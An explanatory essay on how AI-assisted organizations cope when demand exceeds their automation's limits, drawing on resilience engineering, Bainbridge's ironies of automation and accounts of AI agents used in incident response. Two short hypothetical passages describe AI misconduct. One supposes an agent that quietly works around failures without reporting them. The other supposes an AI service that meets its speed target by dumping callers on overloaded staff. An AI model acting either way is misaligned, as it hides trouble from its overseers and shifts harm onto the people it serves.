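# How AI-assisted organizations behave when demands exceed what their automation was built for

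## What it means for automation to run past its limits

Organizations use automation for high-volume work that mostly follows familiar patterns. Every automated system handles some range of situations and workloads well, and outside that range it performs worse or fails. For more than forty years, psychologists and engineers have studied what happens outside that range, mostly in power plants, cockpits and control rooms. This now matters in ordinary workplaces too, because AI systems answer phones, drive cars, run software and raise clinical alerts.

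A city might give its non-emergency phone line to an AI service. On ordinary days the service takes reports of noise, potholes and towed cars, opens the right form for each, and passes one call in twenty to the ten people on duty. Then a warehouse fire sends smoke across two districts. Twice as many residents call as usual, and they ask whether to shut the windows, whether the school bus is running, and what to do about a neighbor on bottled oxygen. The service has no form for these questions. It files some calls as odor complaints and passes on the rest, and within an hour the ten people have a queue they cannot clear.

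The day is invented, but short-staffed emergency call centers already use AI for non-emergency calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) explains that New Orleans uses AI more narrowly, to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is available.

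The imagined phone service is an AI agent, an AI system that acts through tools or machines as well as answering questions. The city is an AI-assisted organization, meaning that its service depends on work done by AI, with people supervising or in reserve. A system's competence envelope is the range of situations and workloads it handles well, and its competence boundary is the edge of that range. Thoughtworks' *Competence envelope as a model for understanding system failures* (2025) recommends the idea to people who build software. The idea comes from research on how systems stretch when events surprise them, much of it by the engineer David Woods of Ohio State University. The boundary may be sharp or blurred, and it moves. Woods writes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that the people responsible for a system easily misjudge where its boundary lies and are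 usually overconfident.

A person, machine or team is saturated when it has used up its capacity to respond to further demands. The effects can be mild; callers to a saturated phone line may only have to wait. Brittleness is worse, because performance collapses suddenly when events push a system to or past the boundary of its competence. An organization guards against saturation by keeping spare capacity, or slack, in the form of people, time, equipment or skill beyond its ordinary needs.

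### Three kinds of excess demand

Sometimes an organization gets more of its usual work than it planned for. Software often copes with this better than people do. A voice agent can hold thousands of conversations at once, as the consultancy McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle* points out, and a human team that could do the same would cost far more. Delta Air Lines reported one such case, covered in PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). When many flights are cancelled, much of what passengers need is rebooking, which an airline handles every day.

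Unfamiliar work can also arrive at an ordinary pace. A new type of fraud or a change in the law produces a few strange calls a day. The automation passes them on or gets them wrong, and the staff have time to work out an answer.

The dangerous case is a surge of unfamiliar work. It is also likely, because the event that makes people call often gives them something new to ask about. The staff's workload is the number of calls, times the share that the automation passes to them, times the minutes each of those calls takes. The table uses invented figures for the city's phone line.

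| Kind of day | Calls per hour | Share passed to people | Minutes per passed call | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 5% | 6 | 5 |
| More of the same work | 2,000 | 5% | 6 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar work | 1,000 | 10% | 12 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar work and more of it | 2,000 | 10% | 12 | 40 |

On the day of the fire, the number of calls, the share passed on to people and the time per call all double, so people have eight times as much work. The ten people on duty could have handled twice the usual number of calls, but no more. Each hour now adds three hours of work for the whole team to the backlog, and a manager who watches only call volume sees only that calls have doubled.

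Why should each case take longer? Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a pattern that they observed in both real and simulated incidents. As trouble departs from the textbook, people have more to monitor, more explanations to weigh and more colleagues to consult and inform, and all of this happens while events speed up. (In automated services "escalation" usually has another meaning: an automated system's request that a person decide or act.)

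Their main example is a space shuttle launch in which AI played no part. A few minutes into the ascent, controllers noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. They quickly calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort. Then they had to brief the flight director, plan how to protect the unit while learning more about the fault, and change the order in which the crew would shut the units down. Controllers of other systems and the engineers who had designed the units wanted information, and a series of meetings covered the consequences for a planned docking with the Mir space station. Mission control managed all this well, but it could call in many specialists, which few customer service departments can do.

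Woods and Patterson also warn of what Earl Wiener called "clumsy automation", which helps people when work is light but adds to their load when it is heavy. Early AI systems for diagnosing faults, for example, explained their conclusions only after reaching them, when operators were already busy with the consequences, so the operators ignored the systems. Woods and Patterson describe a recurring pattern but don't measure its size, so the doubled handling time in the table is only an illustration.

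### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The people who receive the difficult cases may also be less prepared for them than they were before automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and flight decks. She begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and therefore automate as much of the operator's work as they know how to. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not automate, whether or not people are good at them.

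Automation usually leaves people with two duties, monitoring it and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that someone who used to run the plant by hand and now only monitors it may have become inexperienced again. Such a person also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel,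 but an emergency leaves no time for that. Because operators take over when something is wrong, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practice on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as particular responses. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the machine do it.

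Bainbridge argued from a modest number of studies and did not measure how much worse people become at taking over from automation, which later experiments have tested. The argument has still held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that rely heavily on technology, found that the ironies persisted although speed and reliability had improved.

Bainbridge's argument fits a phone line less well than a power plant. The city's ten people talk to callers all day rather than watching a screen, and the harder calls keep them in practice. Bainbridge allows for this, noting that operators who face frequent alarms gain experience through their normal work. But the city's staff lose the easy calls, on which newcomers learned the job and which gave experienced staff some relief. Staff numbers may also shrink. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders, Gartner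 (2026) found that 85% were expanding the responsibilities of their human agents as AI reduced the number of contacts, while 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI.

### Inputs unlike the training data

So far, the automation has at least detected the calls it could not handle. An old-fashioned phone menu does this by default, playing an error message when a caller presses a key with no function. A learned model has no such built-in check. Its developers adjust a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. The result is a formula that turns any input into some output. The good fit is a reason to trust the output when the input is close to the examples, but the formula also returns an answer when the input is far from them, and that answer may not be flagged as a guess.

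A confidence score does not necessarily show that a call is outside the system's limits. Suppose the city's service sorts calls into five categories. A common method gives each category a raw score *z*, computes *e* to the power *z* for each, and divides each result by the sum of all five. The five probabilities add up to one, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If a question about smoke and bottled oxygen scores 4 for odor complaints and 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the other categories, the model assigns odor complaints a probability of about 90%. That number only compares odor complaints with the other four categories and does not measure whether any of the five is right.

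The wording of models that write or speak causes a similar problem. J. Paul Reed, who manages responses to software incidents at the financial company Chime, notes that colleagues can judge from an engineer's tone of voice how far to trust a suggestion. AI, he says in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, is "super confident" whether it is right or wrong. Reed cites the human factors researcher Mica Endsley's view that machine learning does well with plentiful data and falls short in novel situations, which is too strong as a general claim about current AI. Today's best models solve many problems that are not in their training data, and developers can teach them to express doubt or add a separate check for unusual inputs. Even so, good and bad answers to an unfamiliar question can look the same to the person who receives them.

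On the day of the fire, then, some of the most unusual calls are logged as odor complaints and never reach the ten people. The queue understates the problem until those callers call again.

### How widely organizations depend on AI

Surveys of AI use give very different figures, largely because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did. The latest figure is 25.0% of US establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60%, according to Goldman's analysis of Census data, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Because large firms use AI more, the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms.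 *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

The consultancy McKinsey reports much higher numbers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people, and nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. About a third of them worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, which helps explain the gap.

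These surveys, however, don't show how much firms depend on AI, because they count a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one that has an AI agent answering its phones. Figures on agents come closer to measuring dependence. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at large organizations said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22%. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, cites a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals which found that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centers that have only begun to consider the technology.

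### Three views of what to do

Researchers in resilience engineering, Woods's field, hold that surprises will keep coming however good the automation is, and that people with spare capacity must handle what it cannot. Proponents of the capability view expect better AI agents to handle the unexpected cases too, so that organizations will need fewer people in reserve. On the safe-limits view, designers should define in advance where automation may act and make it stop safely everywhere else. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether AI agents stop at their limits, decline gradually, or do damage; whether an organization can see overload coming; whether people can take over when the automation fails; and what happens if the people in reserve are themselves overloaded. It also matters whether failures stay inside one organization or strike many that share a model or supplier, and whether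 organizations will pay for capacity they seldom use.

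## The resilience engineering view: people and spare capacity handle what automation cannot

Resilience engineering began in the early 2000s in response to several accidents at NASA. Woods advised the investigation into one of them, the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021). Other leading figures include Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher who edited one of the field's founding books with Woods and Nancy Leveson in 2006, and Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist and software engineer who studied hospitals and later the teams that keep large websites running.

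Accident investigators usually ask why something failed. Hollnagel, Cook and Woods also asked why failures are so rare, since the systems they studied were always short of resources and partly broken. Cook argued in 1998 that complex systems normally run in this state. Woods, in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), calls it SNAFU, a soldiers' acronym for "situation normal, all fouled up". The systems keep working because some of the people in them notice trouble early and depart from the plan.

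This work is hard to see because people who have adapted to a difficult job make it look easy, which Woods calls the law of fluency. A manager deciding how many staff to keep after adopting an AI system sees a service that runs smoothly, and may not see the small repairs behind it. If she cuts the people who made those repairs, she may notice no difference until something happens that the automation can't handle.

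Woods says organizations give three reasons for not investing in such people: surprises are rare, the organization's record is improving, and anyone who handles a surprise badly must have broken the rules. He replies that an improving record and occasional sudden collapses occur together. Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed in 2000 that systems tuned to withstand the disturbances their designers expected are fragile to unexpected ones. Woods's examples from 2018 are computer failures at the British bank TSB and at Canadian stock exchanges, neither of which involved AI agents.

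### Four meanings of resilience

People use the word "resilience" for different things, and in 2015 Woods sorted the uses into four:

- Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption.
- Robustness is the ability to absorb disturbances that designers anticipated.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch performance past the usual boundary when something surprising happens.
- Sustained adaptability is the ability to go on adapting for years, while technology, staff and demands all change.

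The city's phone line could have any of these without the others. It would be robust on busy days if it had enough software and staff for twice the usual number of calls, and it would rebound if the team cleared the backlog by the next morning. It would show graceful extensibility if staff improvised beyond the plan on the day of the warehouse fire. For example, a supervisor might ask the fire department to record a message about smoke, put clerks from the permit office on the phones, and have the AI service send every call that mentions breathing straight to a person. Sustained adaptability would mean that the city could still improvise like this five years later, with a different AI supplier and mostly new staff.

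Woods told Increment that reliability is a record of past performance, which is a good guide only if the future resembles the past. If an AI service has handled 95% of calls correctly for a year, the city knows how well it works on days like the ones that year. To prepare for other days, people have to practice responding to surprises. NASA's Mission Control rehearsed failures constantly, and Woods said this was more to practice teamwork for events nobody had anticipated than to learn the fix for any particular fault.

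### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods's theory, published in 2018, assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), an essay on a blog about complex systems, notes that both assumptions sound banal. But designers often build systems as though they were false, for instance by not considering how somebody will have to change the system later.

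The theory is about "units of adaptive behavior", meaning anything that pursues a goal by adjusting what it does to its circumstances. A nurse, an emergency room, a hospital and a hospital network are all units. Woods makes ten general statements about such units. He calls these statements proto-theorems, and they rest on accumulated case studies rather than mathematical proofs. They fall into three groups.

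The opening group is about managing the risk of saturation.

1. Every unit's capacity to adapt is finite, so every unit has a boundary. What it has left before it reaches that boundary is its capacity for maneuver.
2. Events will keep landing outside the boundary. A unit that has nothing to draw on when this happens is brittle.
3. Every unit therefore needs some way to stretch when its ordinary capacity is running out.

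The next group is about networks, because units depend on each other.

4. No unit can stretch far enough alone, so units have to coordinate.
5. Neighboring units can enlarge or shrink each other's capacity. A hospital ward that accepts patients early gives the emergency room space, and a ward that holds its beds back takes space away.
6. As units pursue their own goals they put pressure on their neighbors, and each unit keeps shifting its balance between aims such as speed, cost and safety in response.

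The remaining statements describe limits that units can work around but never remove.

7. A unit close to saturation behaves differently from the same unit on an ordinary day. It needs one kind of capacity for ordinary work and another for stretching, and resources spent on either are not available for the other.
8. Every unit sees and acts from one particular place, and no place in the network is best. Headquarters is no exception.
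9. Every point of view reveals some things and hides others. People get around this by comparing several.
10. Units misjudge their own capacity and that of their neighbors. They tend to think they can handle more than they can, and only constant checking keeps the error small.

The seventh statement matters most for decisions about automation. A unit improves on ordinary days by doing the same work with fewer resources, but close to saturation it improves by getting more out of the resources it has. A company that uses AI to answer the same number of calls with half the staff has improved in the first way. Unless it takes other steps, it has also given up people it could have moved to other tasks in a crisis, and its usual performance figures will show the gain but not this loss.

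### Why neighbors have to help early

The theory's main practical consequence is that units must lend each other capacity before the one in trouble is saturated. Each unit has finite resources, so there is a limit to the demand it can meet. Because conditions keep changing, demands move outside the range the unit was built for, and eventually one exceeds that limit. Adding reserves would only raise the limit, and the unit would have to maintain them even when demand was low. Any further capacity has to come from other units.

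Help also takes time to arrive. In the simplest case, a unit has capacity for maneuver *M*, demand grows by *r* per minute, and help arrives *T* minutes after somebody asks for it. The unit avoids saturation only if it asks while

*M* ≥ *r* × *T*.

Suppose that ten people are on duty at the city's phone line, that the workload grows by one person's work every ten minutes, and that clerks from another office need 30 minutes to get ready. The supervisor has to call them when seven of the ten are busy. At that moment the line looks fine and three people have nothing to do. If she waits until all ten are busy, the line will need 13 people by the time the clerks start, and it will already have a backlog. (The figures are invented, and capacity for maneuver is broader than a headcount, since it also includes skills, equipment and permission to act.)

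Experienced people seem to follow this rule without using the formula. Woods told Increment about studies in which anesthesiologists noticed early signs that a crunch had become more likely and prepared for it, even though the chance of one might still be low. He said that anyone who waits for definite evidence will face a much bigger problem. City fire commanders likewise try to keep some crews in reserve.

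A unit that lends staff or time may soon need them itself, so Woods emphasizes reciprocity, an idea he takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. A unit helps now because it trusts that the others will help when it needs them. Strict individual targets discourage such help. If the permit office is judged only on how fast it issues permits, its manager has little reason to lend her clerks.

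The derivation has two weak steps. Continuing change does not guarantee that a demand beyond the maximum will arrive within any period an organization cares about, and a narrow, well-understood service might run for decades without meeting one. Woods answers that people badly underestimate how often rare events happen. Hurricane Harvey in 2017 brought Houston its third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If the label had been right and the years independent, the odds would have been 1 in 500 × 500 × 500, or 1 in 125 million. The estimate was much more likely to be wrong. Houston's floods are a good reason to distrust estimates of rare events in a changing environment, but they do not show that every organization will face extreme demands so often.

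The other weak step is the assumption that neighbors will have spare capacity to lend. They may have none if the same event hits all of them or if they all rely on the same failed system.

### Taiwan's hospitals after a dust explosion

On June 27, 2015, colored cornstarch powder exploded at a party in a water park in New Taipei City. According to *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, the explosion injured 499 people, whose average age was 23. Burns covered 44% of their bodies on average, partly because their swimwear was flammable, and 281 people had burns over more than 40%. AI played no part in the disaster or the response. Most health systems are ready for something like a bus crash, but not for hundreds of severe burns at once.

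*Could we employ the queueing theory to improve efficiency during future mass causality incidents?* compares the two kinds of event at one hospital, the 3,700-bed Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Linkou. A bus accident on a nearby freeway in December 2013 caused 41 casualties, and all of them went to Chang Gung, five minutes away. The dust explosion injured twelve times as many people. Chang Gung took 49 with severe burns, about a tenth of the total, and the rest went elsewhere.

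Within six hours the 499 victims had reached 36 hospitals: 10 large medical centers, 23 regional hospitals and 3 district hospitals. The hospitals differed in distance, intensive-care beds and ability to treat burns, so an even split of about 14 patients each would have made little sense. The emergency services sent 144 ambulances and a bus. Ambulances brought 301 victims and the other 198 arrived by other means, so no dispatcher could have decided where everybody went.

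The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside a hospital. An emergency room can absorb a good deal of extra demand by itself, Woods told Increment, but in a mass-casualty event it eventually needs staff and space from other departments, and faster access to diagnostic services. Those departments have to be ready to change their own work to help.

The explosion fits the fourth statement well, because no single hospital could have handled all the patients, but 36 hospitals together could, at least on arrival. It is weaker evidence for improvisation, because the number of patients at each hospital does not show how much of the response followed existing disaster plans. The patient numbers also do not show how good the treatment was over the following weeks. There is no comparable disaster in which hospitals did not share patients, so nobody can say how much the sharing helped.

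### Three ways that adaptation fails

Woods and Matthieu Branlat described three patterns of failure in 2011, using urban firefighting as their main example. In one of these, decompensation, a unit uses up its ability to respond because the trouble grows faster than the unit can find and carry out responses. The term comes from medicine, where a patient losing blood may keep a nearly normal blood pressure for some time because the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow. When the body can no longer compensate, the pressure falls abruptly.

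Automation can hide trouble in the same way. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot may keep the aircraft level by steering harder against the pull, and the crew feels nothing unusual. When the autopilot reaches its limit, it hands over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. An AI agent that retries failed steps or works around a broken tool without reporting it could hide a problem just as effectively. To notice such a problem, the people in charge would need to watch how hard the system is working as well as its results.

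Units can also work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goals while making things worse for the others. One fire crew's hose can drive flames toward another crew or cut off its way out. Woods gives the example of hospital patients who wait in the emergency room after doctors have admitted them, because the wards have no free beds. Each ward protects itself from overload, and the emergency room fills up. An AI service judged on how quickly it finishes calls could likewise meet its target during a surge by passing callers to people who have no time for them.

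The remaining pattern is persisting with outdated behavior. The world changes, but the organization keeps using a method that once worked and explains away the evidence against it. Woods's example is the Columbia accident. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them, and managers under schedule pressure came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, foam broke a hole in the wing. The accident did not involve AI, but an AI system can also keep an organization using an old method if the system's training data describe last year's conditions and the staff who might have noticed the change have moved to other work.

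Woods matches each failure with a skill that offsets it. Anticipation protects against decompensation, synchronizing the work of different groups protects against cross-purposes, and learning from small surprises before a large one arrives protects against outdated methods. He follows Hollnagel, who has long insisted that resilience is something a system does, not something it has. They also include readiness to respond, meaning resources people can actually use when the surprise comes. Companies that run large websites train this deliberately. They tolerate small failures, even in busy periods, and study each one without blaming anybody, although they expect the next failure to be different.

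### Why people, and what Woods says about AI agents

So far the theory doesn't cover who should do the stretching. The argument for people starts with failures that are completely new. As *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains, the operators have to work out what to do on the spot and then change the system. If they succeed, the system as a whole copes with something its designers never prepared it for. A procedure or a program can't do this if it contains only what its designers anticipated.

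Woods gave Increment an example from the spring of 2020. Medical guidelines called for aggressive treatment of patients with low blood oxygen, but doctors noticed that this rule might not fit COVID-19, and at first they did not know whether to put patients on ventilators early. They formed an informal network, compared results and learned that aggressive treatment could be an overreaction. Software that applied the old guideline would have kept recommending it until somebody rewrote the software.

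Woods recalls in a lecture abstract, *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, that he has been making this argument about automation since 1987. People have often replied that the next advance in AI or control theory will make systems no longer brittle. He points to continuing collapses, such as the loss of Columbia and the failure of the Texas power supply in 2021. But neither was a failure of AI, so they don't show whether a better AI would still be brittle.

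By December 2025 companies were giving AI agents real authority. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) warned that the current course was "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". More capable agents receive more authority, so they do more damage when they misbehave. Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker call such systems "strong and wrong".

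In his account, the underlying problem is one the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1950. A literal-minded machine acts on its model of the world and cannot tell whether that model matches the real one. Its actions can make sense given the model and still do harm. The city's AI service files a question about smoke and bottled oxygen as an odor complaint, which would be right in a world where callers who mention a smell are complaining about it. An agent that could also close cases or send out crews would do more harm with the same mistake.

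Woods adds that modern systems consist of many interacting people and programs, so trouble often comes from poor coordination between parts that each work as intended. He cites a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and the large cloud outages of October and November 2025. In an experiment he reports, AI support helped or hurt depending on how hard the problem was, and having the AI explain itself did not improve how well the person and machine performed together.

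He wants designers to make agents better partners when something goes wrong, and does not conclude that organizations should do without them. He suggests that investigators trace how automation helped or hindered at each stage of an incident. He also thinks operators need ways to quickly reassign tasks among agents, and displays that show what each agent will do next. Developers should test people and agents together while disrupting their work, and agents should monitor their own capacity for maneuver so that they adapt before they saturate.

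The expected harm from a stronger agent is the number of errors it makes times the average damage per error. If a new agent makes a quarter as many errors as the old one and each does ten times the damage, total harm is two and a half times as great. If it makes a fiftieth as many, total harm falls by four-fifths. Woods gives good reasons to expect more damage per error, but no figures on how fast errors are becoming rarer.

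The theory also does not establish that people must be the reserve. Its ten statements apply to units of every kind, down to living cells, and neither of its assumptions mentions human beings. Woods calls the handling of surprises "a fundamentally human capability", and in the cases he has studied, people did handle them. Most of those cases occurred when no machine could read an unfamiliar situation, form a plan and ask a colleague for help. If an AI agent could do these things reliably, it would count in the theory as another unit with its own boundary. The organization would still need spare capacity and neighboring units willing to lend it, but some of those units might be machines.

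### Attempts to measure it

Critics can object that the theory describes failures without predicting them. Woods can say that a hospital saturated if it collapses in a surge, or that it extended if it copes. Predicting the outcome would require measuring the hospital's capacity for maneuver before the surge.

Woods and John Wreathall made an early attempt in 2008 with the stress-strain model, borrowed from materials science. To test a metal bar, an engineer pulls on it and plots the force per unit of area (stress) against the fraction by which the bar lengthens (strain). At first the two rise in proportion. Past a certain point, the bar stretches much more for each added unit of force, and eventually it breaks.

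In the model, the demands on an organization replace stress, and the organization's efforts to stretch replace strain. Within the normal range, staff meet extra demand with proportionate extra work. Beyond it, the normal way of working leaves gaps, which people have to fill by borrowing help, postponing less important tasks and inventing new methods. Each additional demand then takes more effort than the last. Performance collapses when people run out of ways to fill the gaps.

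The model implies that effort per case should start to climb while results still look normal, which a manager could watch for. But she could not use the model to work out how close the collapse is. An engineer can find a breaking point by pulling identical bars apart, but nobody can test hospitals that way, and a crisis changes the hospital that goes through it. Effort and demand also lack agreed units, so there is no standard way to judge whether an emergency room is more stretched when ten patients wait in the corridor or when two nurses skip their breaks.

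Capacity for maneuver can be easier to measure in engineered systems. The motor that moves an aircraft's control surface has a limited range, so a flight computer can calculate how much of that range is left and adjust before reaching the limit, known as saturation. In 2016, Woods and two colleagues used the risk of saturation this way in a control method for handing control back smoothly after a fault. Their success shows that capacity for maneuver can be measured, at least where the limits are physical and known.

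A newer attempt deals with AI agents. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tests ten methods for controlling household robots with AI, on 400 tasks in a simulator. The tasks involve finding, handling and moving objects, and the researchers disturb them by changing the objects, the surroundings or the wording of the instructions. They then calculate three main quantities:

- Recovery cost is the extra planning, movement and lost progress between a disturbance and the return to an acceptable course, relative to the work that remained.
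- Instability is the largest change in the course of a task that a disturbance produces, relative to the size of the disturbance.
- Stress capacity is the highest level of disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets minimum standards.

Stress capacity is the closest of these to Woods's boundary. At each level of disturbance λ, the researchers compare several results, such as task progress and safety, with their lowest acceptable values, where a ratio of 1 is just acceptable. They average the *K* worst ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin *M*(λ). Stress capacity is the largest λ for which *M*(λ) is zero or more. Using the worst ratios prevents a robot from making up for dangerous behavior with speed.

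Four of the ten methods show how little the success rate reveals about the rest:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. AgentEvolver succeeded more than twice as often as CycleVLA but had less than a third of CycleVLA's stress capacity. Woods's seventh statement would lead us to expect this, since performance far from the boundary differs from performance near it. When the researchers added a monitor that pushes a stalled robot to act or give up, task completion under stress rose from 83% to 92%, but recovery cost also rose, from 36.7 to 99.6.

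CycleVLA's score also calls for caution, because a robot that fails nearly four times out of five is too unreliable for a crisis. More fundamentally, the measure records how much disturbance a robot can take before it falls below a standard, which is closer to robustness than to graceful extensibility. The researchers chose the disturbances in advance, and no neighboring unit could lend the robot capacity. They left out sustained adaptability because it takes longer to observe, and they have yet to test whether the results hold for physical robots. They found similar patterns when they swapped in different language models, but the three they compared were small and far behind the best of 2026.

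These attempts answer the objection for a single machine with known limits or a known set of tasks. They answer very little of it for a hospital or a city phone line, because nobody can yet measure such an organization's capacity for maneuver and predict which surge will exhaust it. The theory does make testable predictions. Among organizations that perform equally well on ordinary days, those with more spare capacity and more neighbors willing to help should collapse less often when surprised, and those that ask for help earlier should need less of it. To test this, researchers would have to record these differences in many organizations in advance and wait for surprises to occur.

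## The capability view: better agents will handle the unexpected

Woods argues that organizations need spare capacity to handle surprises, but he leaves open whether people or machines should supply it. Proponents of the capability view believe that general-purpose AI agents will supply more and more of it. Their strongest case is in software operations, the work of keeping websites and other online services running. Most of that work is reading and reasoning, and an agent can read the same records as an engineer.

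A company that runs such a service usually has an engineer on call day and night. Monitoring software tracks measurements such as the share of requests that fail. When one crosses a threshold, the software sends an alert to the engineer's phone, and the engineer tries to find out what broke.

### When attention becomes cheap

Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this arrangement is obsolete. Until recently only a person could investigate an alert, so companies designed on-call work to save human attention. They set thresholds high because every false alarm might wake somebody. They rotate the duty to share the burden, and they write runbooks, or step-by-step instructions, so that engineers can deal with systems they don't know well. As a result, nobody looks at weak signals, such as a queue slightly off its weekly pattern or responses that have become 3% slower, even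 though some of these are early signs of a failure.

Once an agent can investigate alerts, a company no longer needs to ration attention this way. It can run thousands of checks where it used to run fifty, and have an agent look into every oddity. In Tane's design, the agent closes false alarms with a written reason, tests several explanations of a real problem at once, and writes a fix for an engineer to approve. It also checks each software change for possible harm before release. It calls a person only when it meets something new that it can't work out, and by then it has gathered the evidence. Tane thinks companies will need this because agents now write most of the code and people can't diagnose failures as fast as agents ship changes.

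Tane is building a product for this purpose, polylane, and offers no measurements. But the argument fits resilience engineering surprisingly well. Woods wants units to respond to early signs of trouble, and an agent that reads every weak signal could spot them sooner than a busy engineer. Help could also arrive faster. The city's supervisor had to call for clerks half an hour before she needed them, while some of her own people were still free. If she could start more copies of a capable agent within one minute, she could wait until almost everybody was busy. But all the copies have the same limits, so adding more would not help with a question that one copy can't answer.

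More checks can also mean more interruptions. Suppose an agent looks at 10,000 weak signals a day, of which ten matter. If it wrongly calls an engineer about 1% of the harmless ones, it makes about 100 needless calls a day. To make only one needless call a day, it would have to be wrong about only one harmless signal in 10,000. Tane's plan therefore depends on how accurate agents are as well as how cheap they are. Their accuracy is in dispute. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein has written a reply to Tane, and agents have made some incidents worse.

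### Agents as first responders

Several companies already have agents investigate failures first. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, written by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how its AI model Claude responds to failures in the system that tests and releases the company's code. At ten one evening, a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning, and that it was safe to switch the feature off. The colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Malhotra used to spend about an hour on a problem like this.

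Fixed rules still generate the alerts. Claude reads all the relevant alerts and applies written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or leave the matter until morning. One criterion might be to page someone if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. When an incident opens, one agent has several others search the logs, recent code changes and other records, then combines their findings into a report.

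Claude mostly leaves the team to carry out repairs. It writes a fix for the on-call engineer to review and release, or explains how to add capacity or take faulty machines out of service. The exception is a separate agent with Malhotra's own permissions, which can release a new feature to a growing share of traffic and reduce that share if trouble appears.

Half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and in the quickest ones Claude names the cause within four. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the first analyses were right or how long incidents lasted before and after Claude took over, and Malhotra says Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), an Anthropic reliability engineer, calls AI superhuman at reading logs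 but says it still struggles to tell a cause from a correlation.

Amazon has a similar system for the servers behind Kiro, its AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, after a model's answers began to stall midway. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent had posted a diagnosis and recommended a next step. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity. It left the decision to the engineer on call, who replied with one typed sentence. Reading data accounts for 96.9% of the agent's actions, and its access to the company's cloud accounts is read-only.

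A week earlier, an alarm had suggested that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The same agent matched every error to the servers that had handled the request, which engineers seldom have time to do during an incident, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. That finding led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another team's software.

Birol Yildiz, who runs the incident-response company iLert, says in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* that people usually take 10 to 45 minutes to find the cause of an incident. By that standard, 14 minutes is quick, but a good engineer who is already awake could match it. iLert wants its own agent to finish within four minutes, about the time it takes someone to answer the phone and open a laptop.

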